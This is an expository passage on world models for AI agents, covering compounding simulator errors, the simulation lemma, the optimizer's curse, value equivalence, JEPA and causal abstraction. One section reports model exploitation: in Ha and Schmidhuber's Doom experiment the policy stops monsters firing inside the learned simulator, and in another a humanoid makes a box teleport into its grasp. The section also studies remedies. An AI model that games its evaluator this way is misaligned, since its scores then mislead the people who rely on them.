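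The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Anyone who can observe its choices can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

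$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. In the shop, if the agent orders five units when two are in stock, there is a 70% chance that nobody buys anything and it ends up with seven. Suppose the agent repeats this situation 100 times and must choose whether to aim for seven units at most 60 times or more than 60 times. A competent agent will choose "more than 60". If the threshold is 80 instead, it will choose "at most 80". The threshold at which its choice switches shows roughly what probability the agent is acting on, even if it has never stated one.

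The bound also shows how inaccurate the recovered model can be. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate of the 70% probability could be off by 7 percentage points. With 11 sub-goals, it could be off by 22. Even with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of a 1% probability could be off by 1.5 points, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a rare disaster as impossible.

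An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on one-step goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested a simplified version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agent did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings where the agent sees only part of the state.

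The theorem is about what information an agent's policy contains, and does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. For example, MuZero's policy can play Atari well without any search. The theorem also doesn't show that a particular language agent has an accurate model of the web or an economy. Showing that would require evidence that the agent is competent across a wide enough set of long goals, and good scores on a few benchmarks fall well short of this.

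The Qwen Team cite the theorem and argue that an agent able to predict the results of its actions can in principle do at least as well as one that can't. That holds if the agent can ignore unhelpful predictions. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, six of the nine models did worse even with access to perfect predictions.

### When lookahead is worth its cost

A simulation helps only when it changes the agent's choice for the better. Suppose it replaces a bad choice with a better one with probability $p$, gaining $G$ on average, and replaces a good choice with a worse one with probability $q$, losing $L$. If the simulation costs $c$, it is worthwhile when

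$$pG > qL + c.$$

WebDreamer's results give a rough estimate of $c$. On VisualWebArena, it completed 14 more tasks than the reactive agent and took about 90 to 150 seconds longer per task. Across all 233 tasks, that is 25 to 42 minutes of extra running time for each additional success. Tree search on real pages completed 20 more tasks than the reactive agent, but took more than two hours of extra running time for each additional success. An extra half hour per success may be reasonable for a large purchase, but not for finding a shop's opening hours.

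In machine-learning research, even a rough prediction can save more money than it costs. At the prices Lin and colleagues use, a 45-hour training run costs about $640, while a prediction needs only a call to a language model. But a shop's agent can often check a fact as easily as it can simulate it. To learn whether a supplier has an item in stock, for example, it should open the supplier's page.

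An agent can also simulate only some of its actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a world model checks an action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the predicted result looks bad, the system blocks the action or asks for another. The shop's agent could skip this check when it reads an email and use it before placing a large order that it can't cancel. This keeps $c$ low and saves simulation for decisions where $G$ is large. The check can still block a good order, so the shop would need to compare the world model's predictions with what happened to past orders.

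## How do small errors in a simulator become bad decisions?

Small errors in a simulator can lead to bad decisions in three ways. They accumulate over a long rollout. They distort comparisons between plans, because the highest-scoring plan is often one that the simulator scores too highly. An agent that trains in the simulator can also learn to seek out the errors, which is called model exploitation.

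### Errors that accumulate

If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Tests of single predictions don't measure this accumulated error, so the scores that Liu and colleagues reported were low even without it.

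Some simulator errors hardly affect the agent's total reward. If a simulated shop sells one unit too few on Monday, the agent may reorder a day late, and the month's profit will barely change. But if the simulator wrongly puts the shop out of business, every later step is wrong too. When judging a simulator, it therefore helps to know how much its errors can change the total reward.

### The simulation lemma

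The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits that change. Suppose the same policy runs in both the simulator and the real system. Each reward lies between 0 and $R$, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount $g$, so the total can't exceed $R + gR + g^2R + \dots = R/(1-g)$.

The lemma uses two measures of error. The reward error $e$ is the simulator's largest error in the average reward of a single step. The transition error $d$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, a measure called total variation. In the shop, the real chances of selling zero, one or two units were 70%, 21% and 9%. A simulator that used 69%, 21% and 10% would have a $d$ of 0.01.

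Let $D$ be the largest gap between the real and simulated totals, whatever the starting state. Three things can contribute to it:

1. The reward for the current step can be wrong by $e$.
2. A share $d$ of the probability goes to the wrong next states. At worst this costs everything the agent could still earn, $R/(1-g)$, one step from now, which adds $g\,d\,R/(1-g)$.
3. From the next state onwards, the totals can again differ by up to $D$, which adds $gD$.

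So $D \le e + g\,d\,R/(1-g) + gD$. Moving $gD$ to the left and dividing by $1-g$ gives

$$D \le \frac{e}{1-g} + \frac{g\,d\,R}{(1-g)^2}.$$

With $g = 0.99$, $R = 1$, perfect rewards and a transition error of 0.001, the limit is $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9$, out of a possible total of 100. A reward error of 0.001 would add at most 0.1. Transition errors can do much more damage because a wrong state can affect every reward that follows, not just one as a reward error does.

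The limit is often much too high. At a transition error of 0.02 it comes to 198, although the total can never exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the derivation lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, including probability it has already misplaced. They count only the probability still on course, which shrinks by a factor of at least $1-d$ per step. For $R = 1$ this gives

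$$D \le \frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1-e}{1-g(1-d)}.$$

The limit is now 9.0 for a transition error of 0.001, and 66 for 0.02. Nobody can lower it further without extra assumptions, because some simulators reach it. For example, if a real shop earns 1 per step forever, and a simulated shop earns the same but has a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of closing for good, the simulated shop is worth 91 instead of 100, an error of 9.

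Few simulators have errors this damaging. Most errors lead to states nearly as good as the right ones, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The transition error also measures the worst mistake anywhere, even in states the policy never reaches.

An error in the total also doesn't have to change the decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if every plan's estimated value is within $x$ of the truth, choosing the highest estimate loses at most $2x$. If the best plan leads the others by more than $2x$, the agent will choose it. With a simulator accurate to within 9 points, an agent will therefore reject a plan 20 points worse than the best, but may choose the worse of two plans 5 points apart.

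The same paper compares simulating a plan with predicting its final reward directly, which is what GPT-6 Sol did for machine-learning experiments. Direct prediction has no intermediate steps where errors could accumulate, but it can still be inaccurate. Whether it beats a long rollout depends on how good the predictor is.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the shop's agent compares 100 ordering plans that are all worth the same. The simulator scores each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest score will be about 2.5 too high. With ten plans, the highest would be about 1.5 too high.

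Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. With three equal options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three units apart, the shortfall drops to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

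When all the plans are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does no harm, but believing the score can. A shop might pay for a new warehouse system because the winning plan's score seems to justify it, then find that the plan is no better than the old one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for experiments, between finding the best option and estimating how good it is. A manager needs that estimate to justify using the option.

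Auctions have a related problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder with the most optimistic estimate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Running more rollouts averages out random variation in simulated demand, but if the simulator overestimates how strongly customers respond to discounts, every rollout of a discount plan contains that error. An agent that tests many plans will tend to choose ones that look better than they are because of such errors, just as a trader who tests many rules on the same price history will tend to choose rules that fit chance patterns in it.

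The usual correction is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink less reliable scores more. If the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and a score's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the agent should multiply the score's distance from the average by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 above average with $\sigma = 1$, and an unusual plan scores 3 above average with $\sigma = 3$. Their scores shrink to 1 and 0.3 above average, so the familiar plan now ranks first. This correction suits simulators because they are usually least accurate on plans unlike their training data. But the agent has to estimate $\sigma$ for each score, which is often as hard as estimating the plan's value.

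### The monsters that stopped firing

An agent that compares 100 fixed plans runs into the simulator's errors by chance. Training steers the policy towards those errors, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. *RENEW* (2026) identifies this problem, called model exploitation, as the central weakness of reinforcement learning with a learned model.

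The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. The experiment had five steps:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded them.
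2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die.
4. A small policy with 1,088 adjustable numbers trained entirely inside the world model, which the researchers called a dream.
5. The trained policy played the real game.

In early trials, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The random player had rarely, if ever, moved this way, so the world model had no good basis for predicting what would happen next.

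The agent's policy also took the world model's internal memory as an input, somewhat like a player who can read a game's hidden variables. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this made it easier for the agent to find movements that manipulated the memory directly.

To make this harder, they increased the randomness of the dream. The world model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The table gives the average scores of agents trained at each temperature, taken from the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018).

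| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent looked almost perfect in the dream but did slightly worse than random play in the game. The model almost always chose the most likely continuation and never chose one in which a fireball appeared, so the monsters never fired, no matter what the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored well in the dream without needing a clever trick.

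At 1.15, the dream was harder than the game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Any trick that relied on an exact response from the model became unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the agent learned less, though its results in the real game varied much less between attempts.

If Ha and Schmidhuber had gone by the dream scores alone, they would have chosen the worst setting. They could identify the best one only by testing the policies in the real game. That is easy with Doom, but a shop would have to test several policies on its customers.

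### How long a rollout is safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when B is really better. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable if the agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions. Unless the simulator rates all policies the same, it must either rank every pair correctly or reverse at least one. This holds even among policies close to the best.

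Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. It measures distance by the effective horizon, $1/(1-g)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that carry weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transition error is at most $d$. To rule out reversals in which the simulator and reality each prefer their own choice by more than $\varepsilon$, the effective horizon must be no longer than

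$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

With a transition error of 0.001 and a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. At 100 steps, the guarantee rules out only reversals larger than 9 points. Doubling the safe horizon requires a simulator with about a quarter of the error. Like the simulation lemma, the guarantee covers the worst case, so an agent can often plan further without harm. The guarantee applies to systems with a finite number of states and actions.

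### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to keep each rollout short and start it from a state that really occurred. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a method called MBPO on this idea:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits.
2. Several world models learn from the stored data.
3. The program picks stored states at random and runs a short rollout from each, using the current policy.
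4. The policy trains on the simulated steps, and the cycle repeats.

MBPO replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones, so the agent still gets plenty of practice but errors build up over only a few steps. Sutton's Dyna is the special case in which each rollout lasts one step.

On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million. On a one-legged robot called Hopper, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps produced worse policies, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

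Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited errors in the model. A trained Hopper policy's scores in the model closely followed its scores in the environment. Across all the robots, the model tended to underestimate the environment scores, whereas a policy that exploited the model would have scored higher in the model than in the environment. The environments were themselves physics programs, so the study didn't test the method on a physical machine.

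Under Janner and colleagues' first formula for the possible loss, the best rollout length was zero steps, which means not using the model. They then measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, and a formula that included the measured rate could justify short rollouts.

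A short rollout can end before the consequences of an action appear. If the shop's deliveries take ten days, a five-day rollout includes the cost of an order but none of the resulting sales. The agent then relies on its own estimate of what the stock will be worth, which the rollout can't correct. The method also needs real states that cover the situations of interest, and these may be scarce for rare events such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

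A fixed rollout length can be too long for one state and too short for another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adjusts the length of MBPO's rollouts based on where the model seems reliable.

### Penalties for disagreement

Several models trained on different samples of the same data tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. A group of such models is called an ensemble. MBPO picks one member at random for each simulated step, so a policy can't depend on the quirks of a single model. Pessimistic methods go further and subtract a penalty from the reward,

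$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose five models predict the profit from an order. For 5 units, they predict 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10, and for 50 units, they predict 30, 5, 22, −10 and 18. The larger order has the higher average, 13 against 10. If the penalty for disagreement among the models is one standard deviation, the larger order's score falls to about −1 and the smaller one's to about 9.4, so the agent orders 5 units. MOReL, a pessimistic method from 2020, instead ends a rollout when it reaches a highly uncertain transition.

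Pessimism makes an agent pass up good options that nobody has tried. The larger order, for example, might have earned 22. When a failed attempt does little harm, favoring uncertain options can work better, and some older methods reward an agent for visiting uncertain states because the visits produce data. A shop could reasonably experiment with an order of five units but be pessimistic about an order that might bankrupt it.

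Disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. If every record comes from years without a rival shop, five models may agree on a forecast that would be useless if a rival opened. A model can also be far too certain of its predictions. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, compared two world models of a humanoid robot by drawing eight predictions for each test sequence. In a well-calibrated model, the spread of the predictions would roughly match their error. The spread was 67% of the error for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28% for a much lighter one. These figures describe repeated draws from one model, so an ensemble might do better, but training several models as large as the first takes a lot of compute.

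*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate how reliable each generated rollout is, and training gives less weight to rollouts that the network scores as hallucinated. This method outperformed existing ones on several groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation. The network learned from three hand-designed signs of error: differences in visual features, inconsistent depth, and movement that strays from the expected path. The network could miss other kinds of error, and a policy might learn to cause them.

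### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A model is usually most accurate for behaviour like that in its data, so training can penalise a policy for departing from that behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* supports this with an analysis that splits the error in a policy's estimated value into a part due to the model and a part due to the difference between that policy and the policy that collected the data.

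But a policy tied closely to past behaviour can't improve on it by much. If a shop's managers always ordered too late, the penalty discourages the agent from ordering earlier. Weakening the penalty gives the agent more room to improve, but also more room to exploit the simulator's errors.

Amigo and colleagues' experiments show that large world models can work without this remedy. They trained policies from scratch in 64-step rollouts that began from recorded frames, with nothing to keep the policies close to human behaviour. The policies then ran on real robots without further training. A humanoid grasped and lifted a box in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for a policy that imitated people. A four-legged robot pushed a cube into a goal in nine of ten attempts. The imitating policy never got the cube fully into the goal, though it came close in six attempts.

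The policies' success depended on the quality of the model. When Amigo and colleagues generated the rollouts with a lighter type of model, the trained policies failed all 30 attempts across three tasks.

### Fresh data where the model is wrong

At first, the humanoid's policy exploited errors in its world model. In one rollout, it moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved closer as if pulled by an invisible force. The model made these errors even though it had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot.

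Amigo and colleagues used the exploits to improve the model. They ran the policy that had exploited the model on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the old and new data. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, after which the model no longer made these mistakes. People also explored the simulated world through a headset to find other places where the model was weak. The final results come from the corrected model, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. Ten attempts per task are also too few to establish small differences between methods.

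This remedy focuses effort on the errors that affect the agent's decisions, because the agent's own mistakes reveal them. Chu and colleagues make the same point about data that agents gather. The real experiments in LM2LM served the same purpose. Both studies took several rounds, since the agent can find another error once one is corrected.

The drawback is that somebody has to carry out the bad plan. A robot that reaches for a box and misses does little harm, and a small shop could try a doubtful discount on a few customers for a week. A bank can't safely test a lending policy that seems profitable only because its simulator underestimates defaults, and it might not discover the mistake for years.

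## How much detail does a useful simulation need?

A simulator used to make decisions has to be accurate about whatever the decisions depend on, but it can be wrong about the rest. A simulator of a shop needs to get stock and profit right, but it can ignore the colour of the delivery van. What it can safely ignore depends on the actions the agent will consider, so a simplification that works for one set of actions can fail for another.

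### Models that are wrong but choose well

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Many planning methods repeat a calculation known as a Bellman update. It takes a policy $\pi$ and a guess $v(s)$ of how much each state is worth, and improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \beta\, v(s')\,\bigr].$$

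The average runs over the policy's actions and the possible next states. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions will make the same plans with either model.

Suppose the shop has two units in stock, and the agent values each unit left at the end of the period at 0.5. Real customers buy 0.39 units per period on average. A simulator in which customers buy exactly 0.39 units every period is always wrong, because real customers buy whole units. But this simulator and an accurate one both value an order for five units at $-1.41 + 0.98 \times 0.5 \times 6.61 \approx 1.83$ and ordering nothing at $0.39 + 0.98 \times 0.5 \times 1.61 \approx 1.18$, so the agent orders five units either way.

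The two models stop being equivalent if the agent also wants to avoid an empty shelf. If it orders nothing, there is a 9% chance that real customers will buy both units in the next period. Simulated customers never buy both, so the agent would underestimate the risk of waiting.

Every policy or function added to the sets can rule out some models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets include all policies and functions, only the true model is left. Their formula for the size of a model shows how much freedom smaller sets allow. If the shop can order from 0 to 20 units at each of its 21 stock levels, there are 441 combinations of stock and order, and a full table of transition probabilities has 8,820 free numbers. Getting the average next stock right for each combination fixes 441 of them and leaves 8,379 free.

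Researchers usually fit a model by making the recorded transitions as probable as possible, whether or not they matter to the agent. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared it with fitting for value equivalence on three small problems: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Fitting for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the models' capacity was tightly limited. MuZero's model can be seen as a larger application of the same principle.

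The method requires some idea of which value functions will matter, but planning is supposed to find those. In some experiments, Grimm and colleagues used the value functions of randomly generated policies. That is reasonable in a small maze, but a company's past policies may be a poor guide to what it needs to know before a major change.

### One total for two warehouses

Suppose the shop grows into a company with two warehouses. Each week the northern warehouse sells 30% of its stock and the southern one sells 10%. The company has always split its stock equally between them, so it has always sold 20% of its total stock each week. A simulator that tracks only the total would fit the company's records perfectly.

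The company now has 500 units in each warehouse and considers three actions:

| Action | Stock, north and south | Real weekly sales | Sales predicted from total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 units to each | 600 and 600 | 240 | 240 |
| Close the southern warehouse | 500 and 0 | 150 | 100 |
| Close the northern warehouse | 0 and 500 | 50 | 100 |

The simulator is exact for ordering decisions, but it can't help the company choose which warehouse to close. Closing either one leaves 500 units, so any model that contains only the total must predict the same result for both. More records wouldn't reveal the problem as long as the company kept splitting its stock equally.

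*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in medical research. Early trials used diets to change patients' total cholesterol. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. According to the paper, one type of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it, so two diets could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease.

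Even the direction of cause and effect between two averages can depend on the action taken, as *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows. Suppose a company's discounts drive sales in the north, while its southern manager sets discounts in response to sales. If the company changes the northern discount, the average discount affects average sales. If it instead advertises in the south, average sales affect the average discount. A simulator that tracks only the two averages can't represent both cases with a single causal direction.

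### Predicting pixels or abstract states

Builders of world models for robots face the same choice, because a camera records far more detail than a robot needs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2022 against predicting every detail of the next image. His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a survey, summarises the argument: a model that has to reproduce pixels spends capacity on texture and lighting that may not matter for action. In a JEPA, an encoder turns the present observation $x$ and the future one $y$ into lists of numbers, $z_x$ and $z_y$. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first and some further information $c$, such as the robot's action:

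$$\hat z_y = g(z_x, c), \qquad \text{error} = d(\hat z_y, z_y).$$

The encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. But it could also make the error zero by giving every image the same numbers, a failure known as collapse. Preventing collapse can complicate training. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes an earlier model, PLDM, as unstable to train because its objective has seven terms.

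*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested the approach on real robot arms. The researchers first trained an encoder on video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To plan, the program receives a picture of the goal, tries many possible movements in the model, and carries out the one whose predicted state is closest to the encoded goal. Then it plans again. The researchers also ran this planning method with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the same robot data. The table gives the success rates over ten attempts per task, in a laboratory that was not in the training data.

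| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many movements in that time, so each simulated movement took about 1/150 as long. This is strong evidence that abstract prediction can make planning practical, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the two models differed in size and training data, and Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well for V-JEPA 2, and they supplied pictures of two intermediate goals for the pick-and-place tasks.

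*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two models that steer a point around a plane and differ only in whether they predict the next observation or an abstract version of it. Abstract prediction held up better as unpredictable noise increased and tasks required more steps, with the largest difference at 25 steps. The environment is tiny, but the comparison is fairer than the one with Cosmos.

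Generative modellers reply that an encoder may drop details that matter. *PAN* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, argues that a model should have to reconstruct the next observation, because any important detail it has lost will then show up as an error. To avoid wasting effort on every pixel, PAN generates each stretch of video from a partly blurred version of the previous one, which makes it rely more on objects and layout than on fine texture. PAN's simulations became inconsistent only gradually over nine steps, while ordinary video generators could deteriorate badly within five to eight.

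*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's next model, which predicts both kinds of state. A language model writes a timed description of what will happen, and a video model with 29 billion parameters fills in the appearance and movement. The researchers checked every step of 100 simulated plans. PAN 2 carried out 75.1% of the steps correctly but completed only 34.0% of the plans without an error, which was still the best result among the six models tested. Without the language model, it completed none. People can watch the video to see which step failed, which is hard to tell from a list of numbers.

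These results don't settle the dispute, because PAN 2's tests required video, which excluded models that produce only abstract states, and the study measured the quality of simulated plans rather than a robot's success. The direct evidence favours V-JEPA 2 for moving a robot arm over short distances, but a visible prediction has an obvious advantage for checking a long plan before anybody acts on it.

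Neither training objective directly selects the details a decision depends on. Pixel prediction gives more weight to whatever fills more of the picture, so it can neglect a small expiry date on a carton. A JEPA keeps whatever is predictable, so it can drop a warning light that comes on unpredictably. A warehouse robot might need to respond to both. Value equivalence would keep them if they affected the reward, but a model fitted to one reward may be useless for a job with a different one.

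### When a simpler level exists

Some systems may not allow a useful shortcut, whichever details we leave out. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. A formula can give an idealised planet's position a million years ahead without following the orbit, but finding the millionth state of an irreducible process takes nearly a million steps. Unlike the limit that chaos sets on prediction, this one would remain even if we knew the rules and the starting state exactly.

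Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that follow a simple rule. In the elementary kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules eventually produce a fixed or repeating pattern, and others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured that most of the rules that produce complex behaviour are irreducible.

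Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether these rules become simpler at lower resolution. They grouped every $N$ cells into a block and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the coarse cells every $N$ steps. If $C$ is the simplification, $f_A$ the original rule and $f_B$ the coarse one, they required

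$$C\bigl(f_A^{N}(a)\bigr) = f_B\bigl(C(a)\bigr)$$

for every starting row $a$. Running the original system and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarse system.

They found such a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If each group of three cells is replaced by one coarse cell, which is 1 only when all three are 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every finite run of ones shrinks by one cell at each end per step, and a run of ten disappears after five steps. Rule 128 can therefore be used to predict when large blocks of ones in rule 146 will vanish, without running rule 146, but it can't be used to predict the small details.

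A simple coarse version of a system isn't always useful. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable coarse version by marking only the block 01010. Rule 110 never produces that block, so the coarse version is blank after one step. The prediction is correct but gives almost no information about Rule 110.

Complex behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a rule can be simplified. Twelve of the 16 rules that had not been simplified produce random-looking patterns, but the other four belong to Wolfram's class of simple, repetitive or nested patterns. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) used a faster search and found 56 new coarse versions with blocks of up to seven cells, but none for those 16 rules. It is not known whether larger blocks would work. The search can also be impractically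 slow, since the brute-force method would have taken about $10^{28}$ years for blocks of seven, even at a thousandth of a second per candidate.

These results show that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, but each automaton follows one fixed rule everywhere, so they don't show that a company or an economy has a useful coarse description. The test also covers only systems that run without intervention. For example, the total stock of the two warehouses would pass a similar test as long as the company kept splitting its stock equally.

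### Intervening and simplifying in either order

For decisions, the simplified model also has to respond correctly when somebody changes the system. *Causal abstraction* makes this a condition. Let $M$ be a detailed model, $E$ a coarse one and $\tau$ the map that simplifies states and interventions. The coarse model is a valid abstraction for a set of interventions if, for every intervention $i$ in the set,

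$$\tau\bigl(M \text{ after } i\bigr) = E \text{ after } \tau(i).$$

Intervening in the detailed system and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. If the models involve chance, both orders must give the same probabilities.

The closure of the southern warehouse fails this test. In the detailed model, the company removes the southern stock and then adds up sales, which gives 150. In the coarse model, the company first replaces the two stocks with their total and then cuts the total to 500, which gives sales of 100. Adding 100 units to each warehouse gives sales of 240 in both models. The total is therefore a valid abstraction for equal changes to both stocks but not for closures.

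Rubenstein and colleagues proved a condition under which averages work in a simple linear system. In the warehouse example, an extra unit of stock would have to raise total sales by the same amount wherever the company puts it. This would hold if both warehouses sold 20% of their stock, but not if one sold 30% and the other 10%. They also stress that allowing more interventions can make an exact simplification inexact. Someone building a simulator therefore needs to list the actions it must support before deciding what to leave out.

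A simplified model can fit past data well and still be invalid. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 ways of judging a coarse model. The tests used ten kinds of system with known answers, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and electronic circuits, and paired the correct coarse models with deliberately broken ones. Measures of how well a model matched observations didn't reliably distinguish the correct models from the broken ones. The best measure compared the models' responses to random interventions and also checked that changing the variables the coarse model leaves out had no effect.

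For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken model. Rare errors take more tests to find. If a coarse model is wrong in one case in a thousand, about 3,000 random tests are needed for a 95% chance of encountering the error. Méloux and colleagues could run thousands of interventions because their detailed systems were themselves simulations. A company can't close its warehouses 30 times to validate a spreadsheet, but it could move some stock from south to north for a few weeks, which would reveal the different sales rates at much lower cost.

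JEPA models have the same problem. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that accurate prediction doesn't generally mean a model has recovered the underlying causes.

### What more detail costs

Simplifying can be risky, but detail takes computing time, and time spent simulating one future can't go into comparing others. Cosmos took four minutes per action, so planning and carrying out one pick-and-place task took over an hour. Detail also lengthens training. The V-JEPA 2 researchers estimated that training their largest encoder on long, high-resolution clips from the start would take about 60 years on a single graphics processor. They cut this about eightfold by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training.

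A more detailed model also has more numbers to estimate from the same records. A model of one warehouse with 21 stock levels and 21 possible orders needs 8,820 transition probabilities. Two such warehouses have 441 combinations of stock and 441 combinations of orders, so a complete table would need about 86 million. Ten years of daily records contain only about 3,650 transitions. The company could instead estimate two small tables by assuming the warehouses are independent, but that assumption would be wrong if customers who find one warehouse empty buy from the other. With too little data, a detailed model can be less accurate than a simple one, even though it could in principle represent the system correctly.

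Detail can also make a simulator look more reliable than it is. Chu and colleagues note that computer-vision researchers may judge a world model by how realistic its images are, while reinforcement-learning researchers ask whether it improves performance on a task. Chen and colleagues' training of PAN 2 shows that favouring better-looking video can fail to improve physical accuracy. The model's score for obeying the laws of physics rose to 79.1% after the second of four training stages. The third stage used clips selected for visual quality and movement, and the fourth used a model of human judgments to reward videos. After these two stages, the released version scored slightly lower, at 76.9%.

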